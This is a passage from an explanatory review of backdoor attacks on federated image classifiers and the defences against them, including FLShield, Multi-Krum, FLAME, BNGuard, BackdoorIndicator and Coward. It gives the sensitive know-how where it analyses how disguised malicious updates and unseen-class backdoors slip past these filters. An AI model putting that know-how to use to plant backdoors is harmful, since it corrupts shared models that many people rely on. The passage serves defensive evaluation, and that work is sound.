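Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, model the contest between malicious and honest training as a random process. One trainer at a time updates the model, and the attacker needs a certain number of malicious steps, $\tau$, to complete the backdoor. In the attacker's best case, honest steps leave the partial progress intact. In the worst case, a single honest step wipes it out. If each step is malicious with probability $p$, the expected waiting times are

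$$\frac{\tau}{p} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{p^{-\tau} - 1}{1 - p}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\tau = 3$, these are 30 and 1,110 steps. An unseen class should be closer to the first case and a known class to the second. Neves's attacker controlled one client in 1,000, and the honest rounds between its appearances undid only part of its work. This suggests that real backdoors of both kinds are far from the worst case.

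Seddik and colleagues prove that the attacker's chance of success tends to zero if the model's owner picks trainers at random, penalises those caught cheating and relies on honest steps to undo any cheating that remains. In their experiments, checking 10% of the steps was enough to suppress the backdoor. The proof assumes that a long enough run of honest steps pushes attack accuracy below a chosen threshold. For dogs-to-cats, accuracy would probably never fall below a threshold of 50%, because the natural rate is already higher than that. The same problem affects Dai and Li's "lifespan", the number of rounds until attack accuracy falls below a threshold for good. For near unseen classes, the threshold should apply to the lift over the natural rate.

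A backdoor can also stop fading partway. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of attacks on federated surveillance systems, found that attack accuracy could settle at a level where the backdoor still worked, and that honest averaging alone did not remove it. The size of the fluctuations in accuracy after the attack depended on how the server combined updates and hardly at all on the attack's settings. Dai and Li, by contrast, expect every backdoor to disappear eventually, because networks lose abilities that training no longer reinforces. Neves's 700 honest rounds are too few to decide between these views. The dogs-to-cats score was still falling at the end, and the camel score fell another 12 points between rounds 300 and 600.

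A low score also doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Luo, 2026) examined models after three backdoor removal methods had apparently worked. A short retuning attack brought attack accuracy back above 80% in most cases, while models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same attack. A similar test for an unseen class would need its own unattacked control model, because a clean model that already labels most dogs as cats may need very little retuning to label nearly all of them that way.

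## Checking client updates in federated learning

Because a backdoor can outlast the attack by hundreds of rounds, many defences try to stop malicious updates before the server averages them. The server can't inspect the clients' photographs, so it has to judge each client by its update or by the model produced by adding that update to the shared model. Some checks measure an update's size, its distance from the other updates, or its frequency pattern. Others run the resulting models on test inputs.

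### Size, distance and frequency

Norm clipping limits the size of each update. The server computes the length $\lVert U_i \rVert$ of update $U_i$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and shrinks the update if the length exceeds a limit $c$:

$$U_i' = U_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert U_i \rVert}\right)$$

If the limit on an update's length is 0.5, the server multiplies an update of length 2 by 0.25 and leaves one of length 0.4 unchanged. This prevents an attacker from overwriting the shared model in one round with a huge update, but an attacker who sends small updates over many rounds never reaches the limit. The rule depends only on the update's length, not on the client's training data, so it treats known and unseen classes the same way.

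Krum compares the updates with one another, on the assumption that honest ones lie close together. It scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients taking part and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server allows for. Krum uses only the update with the lowest score, and Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest. Both require $2f + 2 < n$, so with ten clients in a round they allow for at most three attackers. Neves therefore used three attackers in all the tests of defences.

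Suppose seven clients each propose a change to a single weight, and the server allows for two attackers. Each score then covers the three nearest neighbours:

| Client | Update | Krum score × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.10 | 29 |
| B, honest | 0.12 | 9 |
| C, honest | 0.13 | 6 |
| D, honest | 0.15 | 14 |
| E, honest, with unusual data | 0.30 | 770 |
| F, attacker, close to the honest updates | 0.14 | 6 |
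| G, attacker, undisguised | 0.50 | 2,921 |

If Multi-Krum keeps the five updates with the lowest scores, it correctly rejects G but wrongly rejects E and accepts F. Plain Krum would have to choose between C and F, which tie for the lowest score.

FLAME compares the directions of client models instead of the distances between them. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8), and 0 for two at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3). FLAME computes this for every pair of client models, then groups the models with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that does not need the number of groups in advance. It discards every model outside the largest group, shrinks oversized updates and adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. In *Breaking the Illusion*, a critical re-test of nine defences, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) credit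 HDBSCAN for much of FLAME's success, because it leaves out clients that are hard to place instead of forcing them into the honest group.

FreqFed applies a discrete cosine transform to each client's update, which rewrites a list of numbers as a mixture of slow (low-frequency) and fast (high-frequency) waves. For a list of two numbers $a$ and $b$, the slow component is $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and the fast one is $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. The idea is that learning a backdoor shifts an update's energy towards certain frequencies. FreqFed compares the low-frequency components of all the updates, groups the updates with HDBSCAN and averages those in the largest group.

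### Behaviour on test inputs

DeepSight runs each client's model on random inputs and divides the outputs by those of the shared model. Clients with similar training data should produce similar ratios, so DeepSight groups clients by these ratios. It also estimates the mix of labels in each client's data from the changes in the network's last layer. A client that trained mostly towards one label produces a large change at that label. An attacker who labels dogs as cats may cause such a change, but so may an honest client with many images of cats.

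CrowdGuard sends the submitted models to the clients in the round, which run them on their own images. It records the outputs of every layer, measures their distance from the shared model's outputs, and uses statistical tests to find outlier models.

FLShield also relies on clients' data. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, describe a round as follows:

1. The server blends the client updates into "representative" models. One version of FLShield averages each group of similar updates. The other builds one model per client from that client's update and those most like it. Blending makes it harder for a dishonest tester to reconstruct a client's private images.
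2. Randomly chosen clients, called validators, measure how much each representative model raises or lowers the loss on each class in their own data.
3. The server removes validators' reports that look like outliers and averages the rest.
4. It ranks the representative models by their result on their worst class and keeps the top half.
5. It goes back to the client updates behind those models, limits their size and averages them.

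### The class with no entry

For a representative model $E$ and the shared model $G$ from the previous round, FLShield's result for class $i$ is

$$s_i(E) = \underset{(x,y):\, y = i}{\text{mean}} \left[ L(G; x, y) - L(E; x, y) \right],$$

where $L$ is the loss on image $x$ with correct label $y$. A positive value means that $E$ improved on that class. The score of $E$ is the smallest $s_i(E)$ over all known classes, so a low score is suspicious. (Neves describes the measure the other way round, with high values as the bad ones.)

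The following invented values show what happens to the two dog backdoors:

| Class | Honest group | Dogs-to-trucks attackers | Dogs-to-cats attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Truck | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Dog | +0.04 if dogs are a known class | −0.80 | No entry |
| Score (worst class) | +0.02 | −0.80 | +0.02 |

When dogs are a known class, mislabelling them produces one very bad value, and ranking by the worst class avoids averaging it with the good values. Kabir and colleagues tested this choice by ranking on the class average instead. The finished model recognised 73.0% of the attacked class, compared with 83.6% when ranking by the worst class.

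When dogs are an unseen class, no validator has photographs of them, so the score does not measure the damage the backdoor does on dog images. Giving the validators photographs of dogs would not fix this, because calculating the loss requires a correct label and the model has no label for dogs.

Attackers can still reveal themselves through the classes that do have entries. Every falsely labelled dog in an attacker's training set replaces a correctly labelled example, so the attacker's model tends to improve less on the real classes. Kabir and colleagues observed this with triggers, where the score fell as the attacker used more poisoned examples. An attack with few enough poisoned examples to pass the check was too weak to work, with an attack accuracy of 3.3% even without a defence. This is less reassuring for dogs labelled as cats, because an unattacked model probably makes that error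 about two thirds of the time already, so a light attack needs to add less.

In the same paper, FLShield reduced the attack accuracy of an edge-case backdoor from 85.7% to between 7.7% and 9.2%, about the same as perfectly removing the malicious updates. Neves got much worse results with five attack methods. In the last column below, the natural rate is taken to be 69%, which is where scores settled after the model replacement attack failed against FLShield.

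| Attack method | Dogs to trucks, peak | Dogs to cats, 600 rounds after the attack | Lift for dogs to cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackPGD | 3.2% | 85.8% | 17 points |
| Model replacement | 0.6% | 68.6% | 0 points |
| Neurotoxin | 1.0% | 71.1% | 2 points |
| 3DFed | 80.2% | 81.4% | 12 points |
| Neves's own | 81.8% | 83.4% | 14 points |

The blind spot is clearest with BackPGD, an existing attack that keeps malicious updates in the same region as honest ones. In the dogs-to-trucks test, FLShield detected the attackers from the loss on dogs and removed their whole group. In the edge-case and unseen-class tests, FLShield again put the attackers in one group but accepted that group in more than half of the attacked rounds.

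All five methods appear to beat FLShield on the unseen class when judged by raw scores, but two appear to have failed when judged by lifts. FLShield rarely accepted Neurotoxin's updates in the dogs-to-cats test, because they usually scored worse than honest updates even without an entry for dogs. 3DFed and Neves's own method got past FLShield with both kinds of backdoor, so the missing entry cannot be the only reason FLShield failed.

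### Known and unseen classes under the same filters

Neves tested ten defences on CIFAR-10 with the same attack method, which adapts to each defence. Norm clipping is a useful baseline for the filters because it rejects no clients.

| Defence | Dogs to trucks, peak | Dogs to trucks, after 600 rounds | Dogs to cats, peak | Dogs to cats, after 600 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 96.6% | 54.0% | 97.7% | 86.8% |
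| Multi-Krum | 80.6% | 8.2% | 91.4% | 85.1% |
| DeepSight | 71.6% | 7.4% | 90.8% | 82.8% |
| FLShield | 81.8% | 0.0% | 93.2% | 83.4% |

The natural rate for dogs-to-trucks is close to zero, so those scores are also lifts. The dogs-to-cats scores are converted to lifts in the table below by subtracting a natural rate of 66% for the first three defences and 69% for FLShield. At the peak, the lower figure in each range is the score minus the highest score that a failed attack reached by chance, which was 80.5% under FreqFed and 87.1% under FLShield.

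| Defence | Lift for dogs to cats, peak | Lift for dogs to cats, after 600 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 17 to 32 points | 21 points |
| Multi-Krum | 11 to 25 points | 19 points |
| DeepSight | 10 to 25 points | 17 points |
| FLShield | 6 to 24 points | 14 points |

At the peak, the known-class backdoor added 72 to 82 errors per hundred dogs under the three filters, while the unseen-class backdoor added at most 25. Six hundred rounds later, the unseen-class backdoor did more damage, adding 14 to 19 errors per hundred, compared with at most 8 for the known-class backdoor.

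The filters also helped much more against the known-class backdoor than against the unseen-class one. What remained of the known-class backdoor fell from 54% with norm clipping to 8% or less with the filters, while the lift of the unseen-class backdoor fell only from 21 points to between 14 and 19. This is probably because honest clients can correct only the known-class backdoor, and a filter that blocks part of the attack leaves them less to correct.

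The lifts depend on estimated natural rates, and the gaps between the three filters are too small to rank them. None of the other defences stands out either. Across all ten defences, the dogs-to-cats score after 600 rounds ranged from 77.2% for FreqFed to 89.4% for norm clipping with added noise.

### How much a disguise helps

Attack accuracy does not show whether a filter failed to recognise the malicious updates or caught most of them but still let too many through. Xu and colleagues counted the updates when they used handwritten digits to attack a CIFAR-10 model, with 4 malicious clients out of 20. They ran the attack first in a plain form and then with updates kept close to honest ones.

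| Filter | Attack | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Undisguised | 5.5% | 61.1% |
| Multi-Krum | Disguised | 60.5% | 47.4% |
| FLAME | Undisguised | 4.5% | 71.0% |
| FLAME | Disguised | 63.25% | 60.7% |

The third column is the false acceptance rate. The digits, the model and the clients stayed the same, so the rise from about 5% to over 60% is due to the disguise. Training on a far unseen class evidently leaves traces that both filters can detect, but the attackers were able to hide them.

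With 16 honest and 4 malicious clients, Multi-Krum's acceptance rates correspond to ten accepted updates per round in both tests. Choosing ten updates at random would accept half of each kind on average. Multi-Krum did worse, accepting 60.5% of the disguised malicious updates and 47.4% of the honest ones. Malicious updates made up 20% of those submitted but 24% of those accepted, so the attackers had slightly more influence than they would have had under plain averaging. Under FLAME, malicious updates made up about 21% of those accepted.

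The disguised attack did even better on CIFAR-100, with false acceptance rates of 78.75% for Multi-Krum and 88.5% for FLAME. But an attack that evades one filter may not evade the other. Another existing attack got 98% of its CIFAR-100 updates past Multi-Krum and none past FLAME.

A filter can limit an attack without rejecting every malicious update. Multi-Krum held the clothing attack on traffic signs to 12% accuracy while accepting 20.5% of the malicious updates. FLAME accepted 34.75%, and attack accuracy was 25%. But in a test with 100 clients and unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, Multi-Krum accepted 44%, which was enough for an attack accuracy of almost 100%. Ye and colleagues, who used triggers, found that a defence generally succeeded if it accepted less than 5% of the malicious updates.

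These papers define "false positive rate" differently. Xu and colleagues use it for the share of malicious updates that are accepted, while *BackFed* uses it for the share of honest updates that are rejected in rounds without an attacker.

### The cost to honest clients

Filtering can also discard many honest updates. *BackFed* found that without any attack, FLAME rejected 39.3% of honest updates and DeepSight rejected 25.6%. Multi-Krum rejected none, but only because the benchmark gave it the number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server would not have.

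Discarding so much of the honest clients' training lowers accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Xu and colleagues, a model trained without an attacker reached 71.1% accuracy with plain averaging, 67.9% with Multi-Krum, 65.5% with FLAME and 53.4% with DeepSight. In a *BackFed* test, plain Krum, which uses a single client's update per round, reached 68.2%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging and 73.3% for norm clipping.

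These averages do not show which clients are harmed. An outlier filter tends to reject clients whose data differ from everyone else's, such as a hospital that specialises in one disease. Ye and colleagues explain that such a client can resemble an attacker because a model trained mostly on one class tends to give that label to other images too, as a backdoored model does. Under FLShield, the same client's model can have a high loss on classes that are rare in its training data, which lowers its score.

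Kabir and colleagues report that FLShield sometimes produced a better model than perfect removal of the malicious updates. They attribute this to FLShield also filtering out honest updates that "do not generalize well". That raises average accuracy, but the shared model may learn little from the specialised hospital's patients. The version with one representative model per client keeps only the top half of the updates, so it rejects half of the honest ones even when there is no attack.

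Rejecting honest updates can also help the attacker. Over 300 attacked rounds, FreqFed removed every update from a model-replacement attack except in one round, when it accepted all three malicious updates and no honest ones. According to Neves, that one round was enough to plant both dog backdoors. The dogs-to-trucks backdoor reached 89.4% success and was still at 15.8% after 600 honest rounds. The dogs-to-cats backdoor reached 94.3% but then fell to 64.8%, about the rate without an attack, so little or none of it seems to have survived.

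A filter that rejects honest clients as unusual can also help edge-case backdoors persist. If only a few honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of a rare input, rejecting them removes the training that would have corrected the backdoor. An evaluator should therefore record how often the filter accepts each honest client and the mix of classes that client holds, and report accuracy on the classes that few clients have.

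### Critical re-tests and newer defences

Ye and colleagues tested nine defences on six datasets, with 30% malicious clients and a trigger that the attackers split among themselves. They counted a defence as successful if it kept attack accuracy below 20% and lowered benign accuracy by no more than three percentage points. On CIFAR-10, FLAME and FreqFed succeeded in most settings, but when the clients' label mixes differed most, attack accuracy was 91.9% under FLAME and 93.5% under FreqFed. FLShield also failed when the label mixes differed strongly. CrowdGuard succeeded only when the clients' images differed in the amount of added noise and their label mixes were alike.

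In Ye and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FLAME began to fail when the Dirichlet parameter α fell below about 0.4. Neves used 0.9, which makes the data less uneven, so those tests suggest that FLAME should have worked. Uneven data alone therefore probably do not explain why Neves's attack got past it. The attack's disguise and lack of a trigger are more likely reasons.

In an experiment close to the unseen-class problem, Ye and colleagues gave each honest client images of only one class and ran an edge-case attack. No client could tell whether another client's labels were right, because it had no examples to compare them with. FLShield's scores ranked malicious clients above honest ones. Honest clients also have no examples of an unseen class, so they can't check labels for it either, even if they all hold an even mix of the known classes.

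Only FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar, stopped that attack. Ye and colleagues warn that attackers can easily make their updates less alike. FoolsGold did not stop the unseen-class attacks, which reached success rates of 96.5% in Neves's test with dogs and 99.7% in Xu and colleagues' test with digits.

*BackFed* reports similarly discouraging results for an edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, in which FLAME caught 7.0% of the malicious updates and DeepSight 7.7%. Attack accuracy over the last 30 attacked rounds was higher with FLAME (58.0%) and DeepSight (49.7%) than with plain averaging (46.6%). Multi-Krum, which was again given the number of attackers, caught 83.5% of the malicious updates and lowered attack accuracy to 35.4%.

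Re-tests can also mislead if they use too few runs. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of defences for federated intrusion detection, first compared methods using three random seeds and found a large, significant gap on one dataset. The gap did not hold up with six seeds. In another setting, the measured attack accuracy under one defence rose from 36% to 48% when the extra seeds were added. The study also attributes a low attack accuracy on one dataset to a weak classifier that had not learned the backdoor well.

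Newer defences try to measure something more closely tied to backdoors than the distance between updates. In *MARS*, Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each neuron in a client's model contributes to malicious behaviour, keep the highest values and group the clients by them. They report that MARS stops recent attacks, including 3DFed, and clearly outperforms earlier defences. It is unclear whether MARS would work on the dogs-to-cats backdoor, because that backdoor can rely on the same neurons that recognise real cats.

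*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) proposes ARGUS, a defence for networks that train together without a central server. Each participant tries to reconstruct a trigger from the models it receives and compares it with its neighbours' reconstructions. The reconstructions are similar if the trigger is real, but differ if an honest participant's unusual data caused a false alarm. The comparison directly addresses the harm that false alarms do to honest participants, and ARGUS reduced attack accuracy from over 70% to below 7%. However, ARGUS looks for a small patch in the image, and an unseen-class backdoor has no patch to reconstruct.

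This work offers little direct evidence about unseen classes. Ye and colleagues and *BackFed* tested triggers and edge cases but no unseen class, and Lian and colleagues limit their findings on split triggers to patches in images. The direct tests of update filters against unseen-class backdoors are those by Neves and by Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues also built BNGuard, a filter specifically for this attack that checks one layer of each client's model for traces of unfamiliar images.

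## Screening for unfamiliar training data

BNGuard, the filter Xu and colleagues built against their own attack, looks for signs that a client has trained on images unlike everyone else's. It checks the network's batch-normalisation layers, which keep a running record of the data passing through them. In other defences, the server trains the shared model on unfamiliar images of its own before each round. BackdoorIndicator and Coward use this training to expose malicious clients, and TrojanDam uses it to leave less room in the model for a backdoor.

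### Batch normalisation

An image network processes training pictures in small batches. Each layer turns a batch into many grids of numbers, called channels, and each channel responds to a feature such as a vertical edge or a patch of green. Batch normalisation puts the channels on a common scale, which makes training faster and more stable. If the values in a channel have mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ over the current batch, the layer replaces each value $x$ with

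$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

The network learns the numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the values 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

A finished model may have to classify one picture at a time, with no batch to compare it with. The layer therefore keeps running averages of the batch means and variances during training, and the finished model uses those. After each batch, the running mean $r$ moves a small step towards the new value:

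$$r \leftarrow (1-a)\,r + a\,\mu_B$$

The step size $a$ is often 0.1, and the running variance follows the same rule. These running statistics summarise the images the client recently trained on, and the client normally sends them to the server with the rest of the model.

Suppose a channel averages 0.50 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.20 on handwritten digits. If digits make up a fifth of a client's images, its batch means will be around 0.44, and after 20 batches its running mean will have fallen from 0.50 to about 0.447. More generally, let $q$ be the share of unseen-class images, and let $m_h, v_h$ and $m_u, v_u$ be the channel's mean and variance on honest and unseen images. The mixture then has

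$$m = m_h + q\,(m_u - m_h), \qquad v = (1-q)\,v_h + q\,v_u + q(1-q)(m_u-m_h)^2.$$

The running statistics drift towards roughly these values. The shift in the mean is proportional to $m_u - m_h$, so an unseen class shifts the mean only if the channel responds to it differently.

### How BNGuard sorts the clients

In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It adds each client's update to the shared model to recover that client's model.
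2. It reads the running means and variances from the model's first batch-normalisation layer, one of each per channel.
3. It reduces them to four numbers: the mean and variance of the running means, and the mean and variance of the running variances.
4. It divides the clients into two clusters with k-means, a standard method that puts clients with similar numbers together.
5. It averages the updates from the larger cluster and discards the rest.

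Take a layer with three channels. If a client's running means are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, their mean is 0.20 and their variance is 0.06. If its running variances are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, their mean is 1.00 and their variance is about 0.03. These are the numbers for client A in the following invented round:

| Client | Mean of means | Variance of means | Mean of variances | Variance of variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
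| A, honest | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| B, honest | 0.22 | 0.06 | 1.04 | 0.03 |
| C, honest | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| D, honest, mostly ships | 0.26 | 0.07 | 1.15 | 0.04 |
| E, attacker, with digits | 0.06 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.10 |

Client D is somewhat unusual, at 0.12 from its nearest neighbour, B. Client E is 0.37 from its nearest neighbour, D. K-means puts E in a cluster of its own, so the server keeps the four honest clients and rejects E, the attacker.

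### Results on digits, clothing and house numbers

Xu and colleagues tested BNGuard with 20 clients. Four were malicious and sent disguised updates that passed older filters. The attackers used handwritten digits as the unseen class. The table gives attack accuracy at three levels of data diversity, and the data is most uneven at α = 0.1.

| Dataset | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
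| CIFAR-10 | 8.72% | 7.90% | 6.74% | 7.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.04% |

FLAME averaged 99.52% and 99.98% in the same tests. The 7.79% on CIFAR-10 lies between the two natural rates measured after perfect removal of the malicious updates, so it does not necessarily come from a leftover backdoor either.

The choice of layer matters a great deal. These figures are averages over three tests, two on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100:

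| Statistics taken from | Honest updates accepted | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 99.23% | 1.50% |
| Middle layer | 66.85% | 51.58% |
| Last layer | 73.46% | 54.92% |
| All layers | 72.69% | 53.25% |

Xu and colleagues explain that the first layer is closest to the raw image, where digits and photographs differ most, and that later processing blurs the difference. The individual tests are less consistent than the averages. The last layer had a false acceptance rate of only 10.75% on CIFAR-100, but more than 74% in both CIFAR-10 tests. Deeper layers evidently keep some of the difference in some cases but not others.

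The clustering method mattered less, with one exception. DBSCAN, which does not fix the number of clusters in advance, let through no malicious updates on CIFAR-10 but 36% of them on CIFAR-100, where k-means let through 2.5%.

BNGuard also worked when the attackers used images of clothing or house numbers. The most informative case is house numbers on a traffic-sign model, because both sets of images are colour photographs taken outdoors. Multi-Krum failed there, but BNGuard held attack accuracy to 5.11% and accepted only 1.5% of the malicious updates. BNGuard therefore does not depend on the attackers' images being grey. Still, close-up house numbers and traffic signs can differ in contrast and texture, and the first layer would register those differences.

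On CIFAR-10, attack accuracy varied somewhat with the network. It was 2.02% with DenseNet-121 and 13.31% with MobileNetV2, where BNGuard accepted 8.75% of the malicious updates. In a test with 100 clients and uneven data, attack accuracy was 9.82%, compared with 4.57% when every malicious update was removed. A small surviving backdoor or ordinary variation between two training runs could explain the gap of about five points.

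### A removed sibling class

All three unseen datasets are very different from the main task's data. BNGuard appears to have no published test against a similar unseen class, such as dogs removed from CIFAR-10, and would probably perform worse there.

The first layer responds to simple features such as edges and colours. Photographs of dogs and cats share most of these features, as well as backgrounds of grass, carpet and sofas. In the earlier example, a channel averaged 0.50 on ordinary photographs and 0.20 on digits. If it averaged 0.48 on dogs, the running mean would shift by 0.004 instead of 0.06, which is fifteen times less. The variance due to the gap between the means would be 225 times smaller.

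BNGuard's success with uneven data supports the same conclusion. At α = 0.1, some honest clients hold mostly one or two classes, but they still ended up in the same cluster as the other honest clients. The mix of CIFAR-10 classes must therefore affect the four numbers much less than digits do. An attacker who adds CIFAR-10 dogs would probably look like an honest client with an unusual mix of classes.

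The server could miss the attacker and also reject an honest client. Suppose client E, the attacker, trains on dogs and its four numbers are 0.19, 0.06, 1.02 and 0.03. It is now only 0.02 from client A. K-means must still form two clusters, and the best division puts client D, the honest client with mostly ships, on its own. The server therefore rejects D and keeps E.

The same problem arises when there is no attacker, because k-means will normally still find a smaller cluster to reject. Xu and colleagues report BNGuard results only from runs with attackers, so the effect of these rejections without an attack is unknown, though a clean run would measure it.

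An evaluator can check whether unfamiliar data leaves a trace before running a full attack. The evaluator only needs to train one client for a single round with dogs in its data, compute its four numbers, and compare its distance from the honest clients with their distances from one another. Repeating this with wolves, pickup trucks and digits would show roughly how far an unseen class must be from the known ones before BNGuard can detect it.

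### Other conditions BNGuard depends on

BNGuard works only on networks with batch normalisation. Many current networks, including most transformers, use layer normalisation instead, which keeps no running averages. The server also needs each client's statistics separately, so BNGuard cannot be used with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates.

Some federated systems don't share batch-normalisation statistics. In FedBN, a method for clients whose images differ in style, each client keeps its own batch-normalisation layers. When the statistics are shared, a defence that adds random noise to the updates can distort them if it treats them like ordinary weights. The noise could even make a small running variance negative, which is impossible for real data.

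Testing a model as part of a defence can also disturb its statistics. In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that trains each client's model to do worse on ten clean images and measures its response. They warn that repeated probing changes the running statistics and can distort the measurement. A server that runs this detector alongside BNGuard should read the statistics first or probe a copy of the model.

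BNGuard requires honest clients to form the larger cluster in every round, which is a stronger condition than an honest majority overall. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random each round, malicious clients will outnumber honest ones in about 4% of rounds. If they form a clear cluster in such a round, BNGuard will accept them and reject the honest clients. A similar error by FreqFed in one round of Neves's tests was enough to plant a backdoor.

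Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know which defence the server uses. They tested several versions of their disguise, but each was designed to make the update's size and direction look normal. The server has no images from which to recompute the running statistics, so it has to rely on the values that a client reports. BNGuard has not been tested against an attacker who knows this.

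### Planting a test in the shared model

*BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) grew out of an experiment with two backdoors in one model. Li and Dai first trained a CIFAR-10 model to mislabel cars in front of striped walls. They then stopped that attack and planted a second backdoor, a pixel pattern with the same target label. The first backdoor lasted much longer than it did without the second. They could see this only after restoring the running statistics from before the second attack, because the change in those statistics hid the effect.

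Their explanation is that both backdoors teach the model to send unfamiliar inputs to the same label, so training on one reinforces the other. They caution that this may not hold for every pair of backdoors.

The defence uses the effect as a test. The server collects images from outside the main task, for example 800 pictures from CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 model, and gives each a random label from the main task. Before each round, it trains the shared model $G$ briefly on these images by minimising

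$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert w - G \rVert$$

where $w$ is the model being trained, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the server's images, and the second term discourages large changes. The server saves the running statistics from this training, puts the original ones back and sends the model to the clients. An honest client's training should make the model forget the random labels. An attacker's training should preserve those that match the target label.

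Each of the ten labels has about 80 of the 800 images. When a client returns its model, the server loads the saved statistics into it and measures, for each label, the share of those images that the model still assigns to that label. It rejects the client if the highest share exceeds a threshold, which was 95% for CIFAR-10. Suppose an honest client's model assigns the same label to between 20% and 60% of the images in each group, while an attacker's model does so for 97% of those labelled "cat". The server rejects the attacker and identifies "cat" as the likely target.

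With a pixel trigger planted late in training, BackdoorIndicator caught 99.2% of the malicious updates and rejected 15.0% of the honest ones. Attack accuracy was 15.5%, compared with 78.3% without a defence. FLAME caught only 1.6% of the malicious updates while rejecting 44.0% of the honest ones, and attack accuracy rose to 88.1%.

The edge-case tests are more relevant to unseen classes because edge-case images, like images of unseen classes, have no added trigger. Across four attack methods and three starting times, BackdoorIndicator caught 28.0% to 81.6% of the malicious updates. Final attack accuracy was 5.5% to 28.6%, compared with 38.1% to 64.3% without a defence. Li and Dai also tested blended noise and the striped-wall cars, but these are all backdoors on known classes.

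The test suits some backdoors on unseen classes better than others. It suits digits labelled as an animal quite well, since the attacker teaches the model to give very unfamiliar images one label. It is less suited to dogs labelled as cats, because an unattacked model probably already labels about two thirds of dogs as cats, and learning to do the same for the rest may have little effect on how the model handles pictures of roses or keyboards that the server labelled "cat".

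### False alarms from unfamiliar images

An honest client's model can fail this test because a classifier may give most unfamiliar inputs the same label. One CIFAR-10 network discussed earlier labelled nearly all images of random noise as birds. If the server used noise as its test data, such a model would score close to 100% on the images whose test label was "bird", and the server would reject an honest client.

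In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) re-tested BackdoorIndicator with handwritten characters as the server's images and found that some honest models approached or exceeded the 95% threshold for certain labels even when the server had planted nothing. On CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator caught 93.0% to 97.5% of the malicious updates but rejected 23.0% to 31.0% of the honest ones. On CIFAR-100, it rejected 43.6% to 47.8% of the honest updates.

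The choice of images matters. For a CIFAR-10 model, the share of honest updates rejected was:

| Server's images | Li and Dai | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 22.4% | 14.2% |
| Handwritten characters | 32.3% | 24.0% |
| Random noise | 41.3% | 57.4% |

The two sets of tests used different settings, but in both, images closer to the main task caused fewer false alarms. The server therefore needs some idea of what the clients' images look like, even though it never sees them.

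Coward, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, reverses the test by checking whether a planted backdoor has been erased. They found that two backdoors with different target labels interfere with each other. The server plants a harmless backdoor of its own, a "watermark", by adding a pattern to some of its unfamiliar images and giving them one fixed label. An attacker's backdoor tends to erase the watermark, while honest training mostly leaves it in place. The server rejects a client if its model gives the fixed label to less than 5% of the watermarked images.

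A model that gives confident labels to unfamiliar images is now less likely to cause a false alarm, because a high score marks an update as honest. On CIFAR-10, Coward caught 99.0% of the malicious updates and rejected 3.9% to 9.6% of the honest ones. It caught 98.0% of the malicious updates when the backdoor used a natural feature instead of an added pattern.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the watermark and keeps guessing its label. Against the most effective version of this attack, Coward detected only 62.5% of the malicious updates, but attack accuracy in the shared model reached only 22.9% because the attacker's imitation watermark interfered with the backdoor.

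Two other cases need testing. The first is an attack that targets the watermark's own label. The main tests used different labels for the watermark and the attack, but backdoors that share a label tend to coexist, so Coward might miss such an attack. The second is a backdoor that needs only a small change to the model, as the dogs-to-cats backdoor may. Such a backdoor might not erase the watermark.

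### Filling the spare capacity

Even a good detector can miss enough updates for a backdoor to build up. In *TrojanDam*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested BackdoorIndicator against long attacks that began early in training, when it is weakest. Attack accuracy rose to 40% before detection became reliable. Their alternative, TrojanDam, aims to make the shared model harder to backdoor rather than to identify malicious clients.

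The idea is that backdoors settle in parts of the network that honest training rarely changes, much like the weight $w_2$ in the earlier two-feature example. If the server keeps these parts busy with other associations, honest clients' models will carry those associations too, and averaging will counteract the attacker's changes. Each round works as follows:

1. The server takes a set of unfamiliar images, the "flood data", adds fresh random noise to them and gives them new random labels.
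2. It takes a second set, the "shadow data", and labels these images with the shared model's own predictions. They stand in for the main-task images that the server lacks.
3. It computes how the model would change if trained on both sets, and how it would change if trained on the shadow data alone. The convolution kernels (small filters that detect image features) with the largest difference are the ones most open to a backdoor.
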